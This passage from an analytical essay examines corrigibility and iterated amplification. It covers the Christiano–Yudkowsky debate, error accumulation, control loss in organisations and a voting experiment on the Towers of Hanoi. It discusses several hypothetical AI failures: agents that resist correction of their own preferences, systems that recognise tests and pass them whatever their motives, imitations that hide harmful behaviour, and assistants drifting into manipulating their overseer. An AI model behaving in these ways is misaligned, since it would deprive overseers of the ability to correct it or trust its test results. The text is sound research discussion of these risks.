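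There was also no known way to get into the basin. In his reply to Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined a useful concept of corrigibility and that no known training method could reliably ensure it.

Max Harms, who proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, is still revising what that goal requires. He used to think an agent whose overseer had died should leave a note, finish any order it was already carrying out and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026), he now favours an agent that stops acting but keeps listening, since people can more easily correct a mistaken agent if it can still hear them. He applies the same reasoning to an agent that, when first switched on, believes its designers have left part of the definition of corrigibility unspecified. Self-correction would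 be most useful in this case, but Harms reports that someone he debated still prefers shutdown. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he writes that no publication from the past year was a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, though he considers Rubi Hudson's work on constructing goals that accept updates perhaps the clearest advance.

### Whether there is a basin at all

In an online exchange in 2020, sceptics and defenders of the basin disputed two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible because it notices and repairs its own drift. The other is that a partly corrigible agent will help people make it fully corrigible. The first claim could be true even if most partly corrigible agents never became fully corrigible.

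The main sceptic doubted that even a fully corrigible agent would be stable. AI systems change as they learn and reflect and as developers adjust their weights. Developers can't measure corrigibility and train against every lapse, because a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons and receive the same score. The system therefore has to monitor itself, but a change might escape the monitoring, weaken it, reduce the system's desire to be corrigible or distort its idea of what corrigibility means. Each additional way to drift makes it more likely that some drift goes uncorrected.

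A defender replied that a long list of possible failures isn't evidence if one argument rules them all out. The statement that 1 + 1 = 2 implies infinitely many others, such as that 1 + 1 is not 3, and nobody has to check each one. Similarly, an agent that wants to remain corrigible has a reason to correct drift in any direction. Another participant answered that the arithmetic cases share a structure, but changes to a neural network's weights may have much less in common.

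To show how the desire to be corrigible might fail, the sceptic imagined an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes as part of trying to help her. After reading more psychology, it realises how deeply she cares about her best friend, and it starts to care about the friend too. It then worries that the supervisor might one day try to hurt the friend, and resolves to help her with everything except that. The AI is no longer corrigible, although adopting her attitudes had seemed to be part of being helpful. It has no wish to undo the change, because it now cares about the friend.

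The defender saw this as a general problem of keeping goals stable and expected more intelligent agents to be better at it. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will probably press one, while an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. The sceptic agreed that the problem was general but said that a system might become capable enough to be dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable. In a recursion, λ would then fall below 1 only at levels of capability that the system may never reach safely.

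The exchange also included a proposed counterexample to the claim that an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility will help complete the definition. In the example, an agent always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception is unlikely to matter, so the agent may seem more than 99.9% corrigible, but it will resist the supervisor's attempts to remove the exception.

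The frog example shows that an agent's rate of misbehavior is a poor measure of its distance from the target. An agent that wrongly believes its overseer cares about the frogs will drop that belief when she corrects it, but an agent that cares about the frogs itself has a reason to prevent the correction. Christiano's argument is convincing for mistaken beliefs about the overseer, but it works for an agent's own conflicting preferences, even rare ones, only if the agent's wish to be corrected is stronger than those preferences.

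### An overseer inside the agent

Advanced agents may consider too many plans for a person to check, so they need a learned substitute for the overseer's judgement. Steven Byrnes examines this idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He rejects iterated distillation and amplification because he doesn't think it would produce very powerful systems, but he wants to keep the agents that Christiano hoped to build with it.

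An agent that maximises a person's future evaluation has an incentive to manipulate her into giving a high one. An approval-directed agent instead evaluates each plan by the person's current judgement. Brainwashing her would earn a high rating later, but she objects to it now, so the agent rejects the plan.

Byrnes draws an analogy to people who take pride in being honest. In his account, such a person admires someone who values honesty and wants their approval. The person might be able to win it by faking honesty, but they imagine the admired person disapproving of the trick while they are still considering it. Other motives can outweigh this imagined disapproval, but Byrnes takes the example as evidence that a general intelligence can work this way at least some of the time.

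The example is weaker evidence about a chain of successors, because the person in it is not designing another mind. Byrnes also leaves open what happens when the learned substitute departs from the real overseer, and how a substitute with her limited knowledge could judge plans that she wouldn't understand. One commenter objected that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, no feedback corrects it. Successors might then converge on the substitute's preferences. If those differ from the overseer's by 5%, the successors' will eventually differ by about 5% too, however strongly each agent corrects towards the substitute. Continued contact with the real overseer could reduce the difference if somebody notices it.

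### When the overseer is mistaken

The overseer may be wrong about what she values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) gives examples, assuming that people can be wrong about their values at all. The overseer might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, prefer advisers who reinforce her beliefs, or misjudge which new experiences and self-modifications are safe. If a corrigible AI helps her act on these preferences, the two together form a larger agent with distorted values.

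Dai argued that this arrangement can be called safe only if there is a second basin, around the overseer's true values, so that she and the AI converge on them together. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start from an approximation and converge on them. Christiano's reason for preferring corrigible agents would then be much weaker.

One reply was that bad values are an existential problem only if they become permanent. On this view, a corrigible AI lets people change their minds, while an AI that tries to learn their values may lock in its best guess. Dai was unconvinced, because an overseer who avoids counterarguments could use a corrigible AI to lock in her own values. A value-learning AI might even be safer if developers could inspect what it had learned about the overseer's willingness to change her mind and see the danger.

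Another commenter thought the basin might be wide in some dimensions and very thin in others. A process that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning might remove them faster than it adds new ones, if people are careful. Dai asked how likely people were to be that careful when, by his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the philosophical questions relevant to AI risk.

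Dai's objection could hold even if each agent matches its overseer better than the last, because in recursive amplification the overseer relies on earlier agents when she judges later ones. A slanted summary from one agent could change what she prefers, and the next agent could learn the changed preference perfectly. The measured gap between agent and overseer would be zero in every round while both moved away from what she would have endorsed at the start.

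### A cargo ship tested on a lake

People can correct an error only if somebody notices it. Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that developers will quickly fix the problems they can detect, but that the most important ones will remain. He compares their task to designing a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake, when the customer needs to know that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear.

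Early designs leak or handle some loads badly. The builder can fix these faults until the ship passes every possible test on the lake, but the tests don't reproduce the stress of an ocean storm or ten years of salt and collisions. To prepare for those, the builder has to estimate the largest forces waves can produce, work out how strong each component must be and test each one separately. A careful builder can succeed, but only with a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

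The lake stands for the period when an AI system has little control over its situation and has learned little since training. The ocean stands for the period after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Gillen uses examples from human psychology to illustrate faults that might appear only in the second period. A person may discover a desire only when it becomes achievable, or behave well out of habits that they abandon after examining them. Someone who seeks the approval of an imagined mentor may consult the mentor only on matters where the mentor knows more, and so stop consulting the mentor as they learn. These people may give no sign that anything is wrong before conditions change.

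In Gillen's view, a willing AI doesn't solve this problem, because it is also speculating about how it will change. The easiest fix is to add training examples that discourage an observed fault, but developers may not know whether this removed the cause or only taught the system to pass their tests.

Christiano's essay had already addressed a related worry, which he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The worry was that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then behave in unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would influence how the system reasons, rather than being an explicit principle it could reconsider. This makes one route to failure less likely, but developers still don't know whether the learned way of reasoning will survive other changes.

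Gillen accepts that fixing each visible problem improves the odds, but expects the benefit to level off once visible problems run out. Developers might instead take the system through the changes slowly, testing and retraining it as it does research, but Gillen argues that a system capable of such research could recognise the tests and pass them whatever its motives. Reading the system's written reasoning may help, but it can't reveal a motive that the system hasn't yet discovered. A future system might also consider the consequences of writing a thought down before writing it.

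Commenters challenged the argument by asking why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the system starts to encounter problems and reports them while it is still willing to help. Gillen agreed that there could be. For example, an AI's knowledge advantage over its overseer might grow gradually, giving it time to report that it was consulting her judgement less often. He expected many other changes to be more abrupt, since people often stop endorsing a habit as soon as they recognise it as a problem. One reply pointed out that people often lose their religion gradually, as their doubts grow, and Gillen thought this was a decent analogy. Self-correction could therefore catch some faults that earlier tests had missed.

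Another commenter argued that an AI uncertain about what people want will keep learning from their corrections. If a correction seems almost impossible given its current beliefs, the commenter said, a good reasoner should look for explanations it hasn't considered. Gillen answered that such an agent eventually stops being correctable, and that learning more would not lead it to fix the important design errors.

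*Corrigibility* (2025), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of uncertainty failing in this way. An AI wants to make people happy and considers only two theories, that one drug produces the most pleasure or that another does. When people resist the first drug, the AI corrects itself only by switching to the second. It learns from their resistance but still won't let them turn it off, because it never considers that drugging people might be the mistake.

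Gillen concluded that gradual improvement of this kind is "near guaranteed to fail". He based this estimate on imagining ways an AI's design could pass every test and later go wrong, and he admits that looking for flaws may lead him to overestimate their number. The ship analogy shows that passing tests is not enough when conditions change. It doesn't show how many serious faults a trained system would still have, or how many of them the system would report in time.

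### Detectable and undetectable errors

Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect λ to be below 1 when an error is detectable and the agent's wish for correction is stronger than any attachment to the error. The agent can report the error, the overseer can say what she prefers, and each round is another chance to fix it. If neither of them can detect the error, the agent may still want correction, but it doesn't know what to fix. The error may then disappear for some other reason, persist, or grow, and Christiano's argument doesn't show which will happen.

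Even a small share of undetectable error can matter over many rounds. Suppose each round adds one unit of error, of which 0.9 is detectable, and each agent removes half of the detectable error it inherits. The detectable error settles at 1.8 units. If the undetectable error accumulates, it reaches one unit after ten rounds and five after fifty. Between rounds ten and fifty, the total error rises from 2.8 to 6.8 units, while the measured error stays at about 1.8.

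If 99% of each round's new error were detectable instead of 90%, the hidden error would grow a tenth as fast. Making agents more eager to correct the errors they can already detect would not slow this growth.

Repairs that only conceal errors make the problem worse. Suppose the detectable share is still 90%, but each agent hides a tenth of the error it appears to remove. After fifty rounds, the hidden error is about 9.3 units instead of five, though the measurements are the same.

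## The case that small imperfections break the whole

Voting and self-correction both rely on the assumption that good design can keep the amount of error small. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that this may not be enough to make a system safe. In his view, a system can pursue bad ends even if all its parts are well-intentioned, and an imitation of a trustworthy person can be very accurate on average and still be dangerous.

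Yudkowsky published these objections to Christiano's scheme with Christiano's replies inserted, and warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. Part of his difficulty was that it has many adjustable settings, such as how long each simulated person works, how clever that person is and how exactly the model imitates them. Christiano could often answer an objection by choosing suitable settings, but Yudkowsky thought the choice usually made some other problem worse. He couldn't find one combination that made the whole scheme work.

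### Good people running a machine they don't understand

Neither man believes that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. Yudkowsky explained why with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces replies that make sense to Chinese readers outside. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If so, the man's other qualities may not carry over to the system either. For example, if the system orders a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

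Christiano had described to Yudkowsky what a large amplified system might look like before distillation. In it, people who each live for a single day pass around one another's phone numbers, and nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room bureaucracy. He argued that an agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the network's error without computing the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. The hypothetical tree consists of clever workers who start the day knowing arithmetic, can master algebra by evening, and then stop work for good. A colleague could explain a second derivative to them as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no similar picture that would let someone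 without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design, and he doubted that such a person would invent one. If the tree produces the technique anyway, its members must be carrying out some larger procedure that none of them understands. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program.

Suppose all the workers are kind and are allowed to break the rules whenever they see something wrong. They still can't steer the system, because people who don't understand the technique can't tell whether the design that uses it will do good or harm.

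Yudkowsky endorsed a more general version of this point in the comments under Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). On this view, if a system's plans reliably bring about chosen results far in the future, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. If no single worker did, then the system as a whole did, and the workers were only the hardware it ran on.

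Christiano replied to the 2018 version that he wasn't relying on good qualities passing from parts to wholes. He thought systems become misaligned because of specific optimization pressures, meaning searches for whatever scores best by a standard that differs from what people want. He planned to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimization, and repeat.

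Christiano conceded that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization. For instance, a tree of agents might run an evolutionary search for the answers that its members approve of most. If the search became much cleverer than the members, Yudkowsky would expect it to find ways to manipulate them. They therefore disagree about whether a tree can do hard intellectual work without such a search. Christiano wanted to settle this by experimenting on simple, concrete tasks. He guessed that agents dividing up the work could achieve things that looked to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

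Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. AlphaGo's neural network suggests moves, a search looks further ahead to improve on them, and the network then trains on the improved moves. Christiano offered this as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so the system always has an outside standard to learn from.

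He asked readers to imagine a different Go-playing network, one that improves its move somewhat if it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to jump to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, run the second network from there for another 200 steps, and so on. The result can only approach the choice of move that the original network would eventually have settled on, and nothing in the training checks whether that choice is good. Amplification likewise works only if the people at its base would become very capable given unlimited time.

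Christiano accepted this limit. He believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos than about the version he had heard described. In that version, the first agents are less able than an average human, and each simulated person works for one day because training needs many finished examples. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and a day each would ever invent the wheel.

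### Small differences of the wrong kind

The scheme's use of imitation excited Yudkowsky. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, whereas a system trained to win the person's approval may not be. For example, developers can easily check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes doesn't rule out a program that also transmits signals, but an exact imitation of a human programmer would write one only if the programmer would.

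How much of this guarantee an inexact copy keeps depends on how it differs from the original. Suppose developers know that an imitation behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide a transmitter, because being slightly less clever gives nobody a reason to hide one. But if developers know only that human judges can't tell an imitation from a person, it could have any harmful property that the judges can't detect. Developers would have no grounds for trusting this second imitation, even if it did better than the first in every test of resemblance.

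A small average difference is no more reassuring. Suppose an imitation writes a million messages, and all but one are exactly what the person would have written. The other sends a password to a stranger. The imitation is excellent by almost any average, but harm doesn't have to be proportional to the number of messages that differ, so a single message can do serious damage.

Such rare differences also take a lot of human labour to find. In Yudkowsky's example, a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor could corrupt the output by tampering with a billion of them. To do so, it has to assign some probability to its fake messages, which lowers the probability it gives to genuine ones by about one part in a million. Each comparison with a real person is therefore very weak evidence against it. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million comparisons, or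 fourteen million if developers start with a million predictors, some of which will do well by luck. Each comparison uses a day of someone's work, so fourteen million would take about 38,000 years of labour.

Christiano thought that a better method could, under plausible assumptions, work with a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about such ensembles for other reasons, and had more hope for verifying what a model does and making its workings visible.

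Yudkowsky's objection leaves developers with an awkward choice. Imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go just like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. A human is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. An AI that imitated people perfectly would therefore probably be more capable than any of them, and developers would need to control it before the scheme could begin. They could instead use a weaker AI that imitated people less exactly, but then they would need some other reason to trust the result.

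Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He relied instead on two safeguards. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines an agent's actions with access to the agent's internal workings, for example through a second model that shares the agent's weights and explains what the agent is doing. The second is a set of methods for finding situations in which an agent would behave badly, or for showing that there are none. He considered both hard problems, and said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if either proved impossible.

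This answer changes which errors have to stay small. The more capable overseer comes from amplifying earlier agents, so it is trustworthy only if the earlier oversight worked. An agent can make many ordinary mistakes without endangering the scheme, but if the overseer misses an agent's hidden purpose in one round, that agent may help oversee the next round.

### Imitations of imitations

Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows, and called a copy of a person with that much imperfection a D-imitation. Once many of these copies work together, the next round of training has to imitate the whole group. The result is a DD-imitation, an imperfect imitation of a system made from imperfect imitations. He asked whether a DD-imitation would still be good in the way the original people were.

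We can't infer whether errors will compound from the quality of the first imitation. A slightly less able version of the same person is easy to imagine, because people differ in ability, but it is less clear what a slightly less able organisation is like. A hospital could become 1% worse because all its doctors work a little more slowly, or because nobody checks for allergies any more. Similarly, a model trained to reproduce the results of a tree could lose a little accuracy everywhere, or drop a safeguard that matters only in rare cases.

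Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. Developers would have to build AIs that could learn both kinds of imitation before some other AI caused a catastrophe. Both kinds would have to preserve people's goodness robustly. The combined system would have to be able to perform a pivotal act, an action that decisively changes the world's chances of surviving AI, while its members' good intentions still governed what it did.

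Developers would also need either one powerful AI that they could trust to imitate faithfully, or a way to combine many AIs they couldn't trust without too much slowdown. Yudkowsky asked why developers who had the trusted AI wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful system directly. He could accept a slowdown of about 20 times, but not a million. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to the scheme.

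Christiano replied that imperfect copies need not be dangerous. If oversight and the other safeguards work, developers can keep training imitations that "mess up all over the place" but do no harmful optimization. These copies might be too incompetent to be useful, and amplification would have to remedy that.

Errors add up to much more when they all go in the same direction than when they are random. Suppose 10,000 calls each push an answer one unit away from the truth. If the pushes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the final answer is typically off by about 100 units. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by 10,000. Errors can line up this way when a system optimizes for the wrong thing, and an optimizing system can also put them where they do the most damage.

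Christiano's position therefore survives the objection that any imprecision is fatal, but it is more vulnerable to the question of how anyone would know that no harmful optimization is taking place. Another critic described how such optimization might start by accident. A person runs several copies of an assistant on the same problem and stops as soon as one offers a plan she likes. Distillation then trains the next assistant to produce likeable plans quickly. After a few more rounds, the assistants may have become very good at manipulating her, though nobody intended this. Developers could change this habit once they noticed it, but the critic doubted that fixing such cases one by one would ever show that none were left.

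The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can tell harmless incompetence from a hidden purpose. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to imitate even people with an IQ of 90 well enough to keep working inside a strange bureaucracy would be powerful enough to hide things from its developers. Christiano thinks that each agent can be examined by a somewhat more capable system. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but said that other approaches to alignment would have to solve them too.

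### Random errors in copies of Bob

In the 2021 discussion under Hubinger's post, Edouard Harris imagined a clever and trustworthy man called Bob. If developers could run an exact copy of Bob's brain a million times faster, the copy could spend a million years working out how to make AI safe. Since they can't, they might train a model to imitate his behaviour and run that instead. Yudkowsky answered that "the imitated Bobs are imperfect", and that they would kill people if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work.

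Harris then restated the objection as a claim that the biggest risk comes from copying Bob rather than from his character, and that this risk remains even if the copying errors are random. On this view, developers who could make those errors as small as their doubts about Bob would already have built a general AI, and somebody else would have built one years earlier by an easier method. Yudkowsky called this "closer" and added that sufficiently complicated uses would break even a faithful copy of Bob.

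Neither of them explained why random errors should be so dangerous when voting can remove many of them. One possible answer is that a random error may occur during training, which would give every copy of Bob the same flaw. For example, a slight tendency to trust confident-sounding answers could arise without an adversary choosing it, and would affect all 10,000 calls in the same direction. This makes the objection plausible, but it doesn't show that the flaw would be fatal rather than merely unhelpful.

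Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky about straightforward imitation. A model that merely behaves like Bob may have a goal of its own that happens to produce similar behaviour, so he considered it unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. But he thought that amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe, and he hoped to find a natural type of agent that really tries to imitate the amplified Bob and never has a reason to deceive anyone. Amplified Bob might still be too limited, as Hubinger suspected that HCH would not be capable enough for a pivotal act.

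### Why well-meaning bureaucracies fail

HCH, a tree of people who each handle part of a problem, resembles a large organisation, and large organisations often perform badly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that much of the optimism about HCH comes from a mistaken idea of why they perform badly. He argued that rigid orders aren't the reason, because instructions never cover every case and junior staff constantly have to use their own judgement. He also rejected selfishness as the reason, because most people in bureaucracies mean well. Some organisations, such as intelligence agencies, exist largely to help a person at the top make decisions, as HCH would, but he had not found them any less dysfunctional than the rest.

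His explanation is that people rarely find good new ways to divide a problem. It is also hard to judge somebody's work without knowing the subject. A software manager may explain the whole project at length and still receive a program that solves the wrong problem, because her words only approximated what she wanted.

A commenter replied that this might make HCH wasteful without making it misaligned. Copies of a careful person could spend more than 99% of their effort on checking. The person at the top could first send the question unaltered to many teams and have other teams criticise their answers. Any worker could look up the original context or ask what an instruction meant. If all this failed, the copies might admit that they couldn't answer.

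As with voting, distillation after each round would keep the work of so much checking from multiplying with depth. But the commenter conceded that such elaborate arrangements would take too many resources in a system people could actually train, and that his case was harder to make for that system than for the ideal tree.

Wentworth answered that extra effort doesn't help people who don't know where to direct it. Someone who can't distinguish an expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't identify a good judge of experts either. If she asked copies of herself which questions to ask, they would have the same difficulty. Watching the tree at work wouldn't show her what it had overlooked unless she already knew. The commenter thought nobody could write a complete list of safeguards in advance, and trusted a hand-picked team to find what was needed as it went along. Wentworth and the commenter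 disagree about how far a capable person can recognise the limits of her own understanding.

Someone also replied to Wentworth that real employees compete for credit, while copies of one person would not. Wentworth pointed to start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic, whose members spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everybody had been honest before the change, but the price let them see how much of a burden their choices placed on the others. This supports the view that coordination is partly a problem of information. However, a tree with unlimited free labour might simply calculate that burden, and nobody in the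 exchange established why that would not be enough.

### A formula for control loss

Economists have studied how control weakens in organisations even when everyone wants the same thing. In a model by Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every level and there are n levels, the fraction A that reaches the bottom is

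A = αⁿ⁻¹.

If each level carries out 90% of the intentions of the level above it, a firm with four levels carries out 73% of the top manager's intentions, a firm with seven levels 53%, and a firm with eleven levels 35%.

Williamson based the idea partly on Frederic Bartlett's experiments with chains of people who each reproduced the previous person's version of a story or picture. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his account of an owl drawing that became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it. Bartlett's subjects were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

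Control loss also limits the size at which a firm makes the most profit. Suppose each manager supervises ten people. Each production worker costs one unit, including a share of the managers' pay, and would bring in two units if the top manager's intentions arrived intact. If a fraction α of those intentions survives each step down a firm of n levels, profit per worker is 2αⁿ⁻¹ − 1. With α at 90%, a firm of seven levels has a million production workers and earns about 63,000 units, while a firm of eight levels loses about 434,000. If α rises to 95%, the most profitable number of levels doubles to fourteen.

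The model also shows that error can become large under the recurrence eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + δ even when λ is below 1. If error is the fraction of intentions lost, each new level turns an error of e into αe + (1 − α). Here λ is α, which is below 1, so inherited error doesn't grow. But δ is 1 − α, so the ceiling δ/(1 − λ) is 100%, and the top manager's loss of control approaches that ceiling as levels are added.

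Real hierarchies are fairly shallow. In a 2002 doctoral thesis, Canbäck reported that no American business had more than ten levels at the time of his research. That fits Williamson's model, although firms may stop growing for other reasons.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn went further and argued that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated an honest subordinate and a manager who uses the subordinate's answers to decide what to ask next. Control collapsed within 100 decisions in eight of ten runs, and it collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran longer. But the result depends heavily on one assumption. In an earlier version, the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to the quality of the manager's requests, and control fluctuated without collapsing. The collapse appeared when they raised the quality of the request to the power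 of 1.2, which made poor requests do disproportionate damage. They based this change on experiments in the tradition of Bartlett's, but they chose the exponent themselves.

The comparison with firms fails in several ways. Williamson assumed that an intention lost at one level stays lost. The economists Marris and Mueller objected that good monitoring could shrink errors on the way down. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this objection because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their point holds if each person sees only the previous copy. In a tree of AI calls, software can give every worker the exact wording of the first question, so a later worker can correct an earlier misreading. Firms can add checks too. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated mentoring and a second chain of authority in hierarchies of three to eleven levels. But firms have to pay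 people for this work, whereas running another copy of a model may be cheap.

Other differences make the tree look worse. A firm that carries out half of its manager's intentions may still sell plenty of goods, while half of a mathematical proof is usually worthless. In Williamson's model, lost effort is wasted, so a hierarchy with very little control left is merely feeble. Christiano expected this kind of failure from clumsy imitations. Yudkowsky feared that the missing control would pass to an optimization process that nobody in the hierarchy understood, which Williamson's formula does not include.

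## Whether errors are independent enough to be voted out

If an AI system's mistakes are clumsy but harmless, as Christiano hoped, voting among its copies can remove the mistakes they don't share. The reliability of a deep tree then depends on how many mistakes the copies have in common.

### How much overlap a tree can tolerate

Suppose a single call fails at rate ε, and a share c of its failures are common to all copies. A vote among enough copies removes nearly all the other failures, leaving a rate of about cε. If the next level needs n correct answers, it fails at a rate of about ncε, which is lower than ε only if c is below 1/n. For a level that makes ten calls, the error rate falls only if fewer than one failure in ten is common to all copies.

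Suppose a single call fails with probability ε = 1%. If 5% of failures are common to all copies, voting among many copies reduces each call's failure rate to 0.05%, and a level of ten calls fails about 0.5% of the time, half as often as a single call without voting. If 20% of failures are common to all copies, the same level fails about 2% of the time, twice as often as a single call without voting, so error grows no matter how many copies vote.

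A value of c below 1/n is enough for one level but may not be enough for several. Voting removes the independent failures and leaves the common ones, so a larger share of the failures at the next level is common. The table below illustrates this with calculated, not measured, figures for ten calls per level and majority votes of three. It assumes that votes are counted correctly and that every copy of a subtree contains the same questions.

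| Share of single-call failures common to all copies | Single call | After 1 level | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.2% | 18% | 86% |

In the 5% row, voting seems to work at the first level, but about 65% of the remaining failures are shared by all copies, far above the limit of one in ten. The next vote can therefore remove few failures, and the failure rate rises about sixfold. Even when 1% of failures are shared, the tree is no better than a single call after two levels, and much worse after three.

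Dividing the task differently in each subtree can help, but developers need to add new variation at every level to keep c below 1/n all the way up the tree.

A model answers most questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A vote over many attempts usually corrects these errors, except on questions where a wrong answer is the model's most likely response.

### A million moves without a mistake

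Voting can support very long calculations when such questions are rare enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which a team from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin published in November 2025, demonstrates this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, by moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

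The team used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the long history of the game. It returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which were included in the next call.

To choose each move, the system used a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. It kept drawing answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

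pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If errors are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is this probability raised to the power s:

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose p is 0.99. Without voting, a run of a million steps has practically no chance of being error-free. With k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of an error-free run is 36%. With k = 4, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to 99%.

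Each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a margin only one vote larger, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The number of calls also stays modest, at just over four per step for k = 4.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, so the team tested this before the main run. They had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But this test could detect only strong dependence. At an error rate of around one in a thousand, each pass would contain about ten mistakes. Even if a tenth of those recurred in the second pass on average, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no overlap.

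The full run was a more sensitive test, and it revealed dependence between errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. The team found many more such steps when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and in some of them the model had misread the position and then reasoned in circles. The final system therefore discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, and drew new ones. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps at which both votes were wrong.

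One step still took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the team published for this step, the model read one of the stacks upside down, mistaking disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and proposed putting disk 13 on it. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong vote and helped the right answer pull ahead. If one version of this misreading had been the model's most likely response, more votes would only have confirmed it.

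Errors on this task were independent enough to be voted out, since the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Its true rate of wrong decisions is therefore probably below three per million. If the model's individual answers were wrong about once in a thousand, fewer than 0.3% of its errors were ones that voting can't remove.

The task was unusually favourable, however. Its steps are much alike, and each has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. The prompt also contained the whole strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The team acknowledged that a short conventional program could do the same. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan, and left finding one for later work. A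 recursion that helps people with unfamiliar problems has to find a plan as well as carry it out.

Small steps were also essential. If each call makes m moves and the system votes on whole sequences, the cost contains a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the probability of getting a single move right, because sampled sequences are rarely correct throughout. At p = 0.99, asking each call for a thousand moves would make the task well over ten thousand times as expensive.

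Failures are more repetitive on some other tasks. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. They counted how many problems each model solved at least once, and models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could have very different totals.

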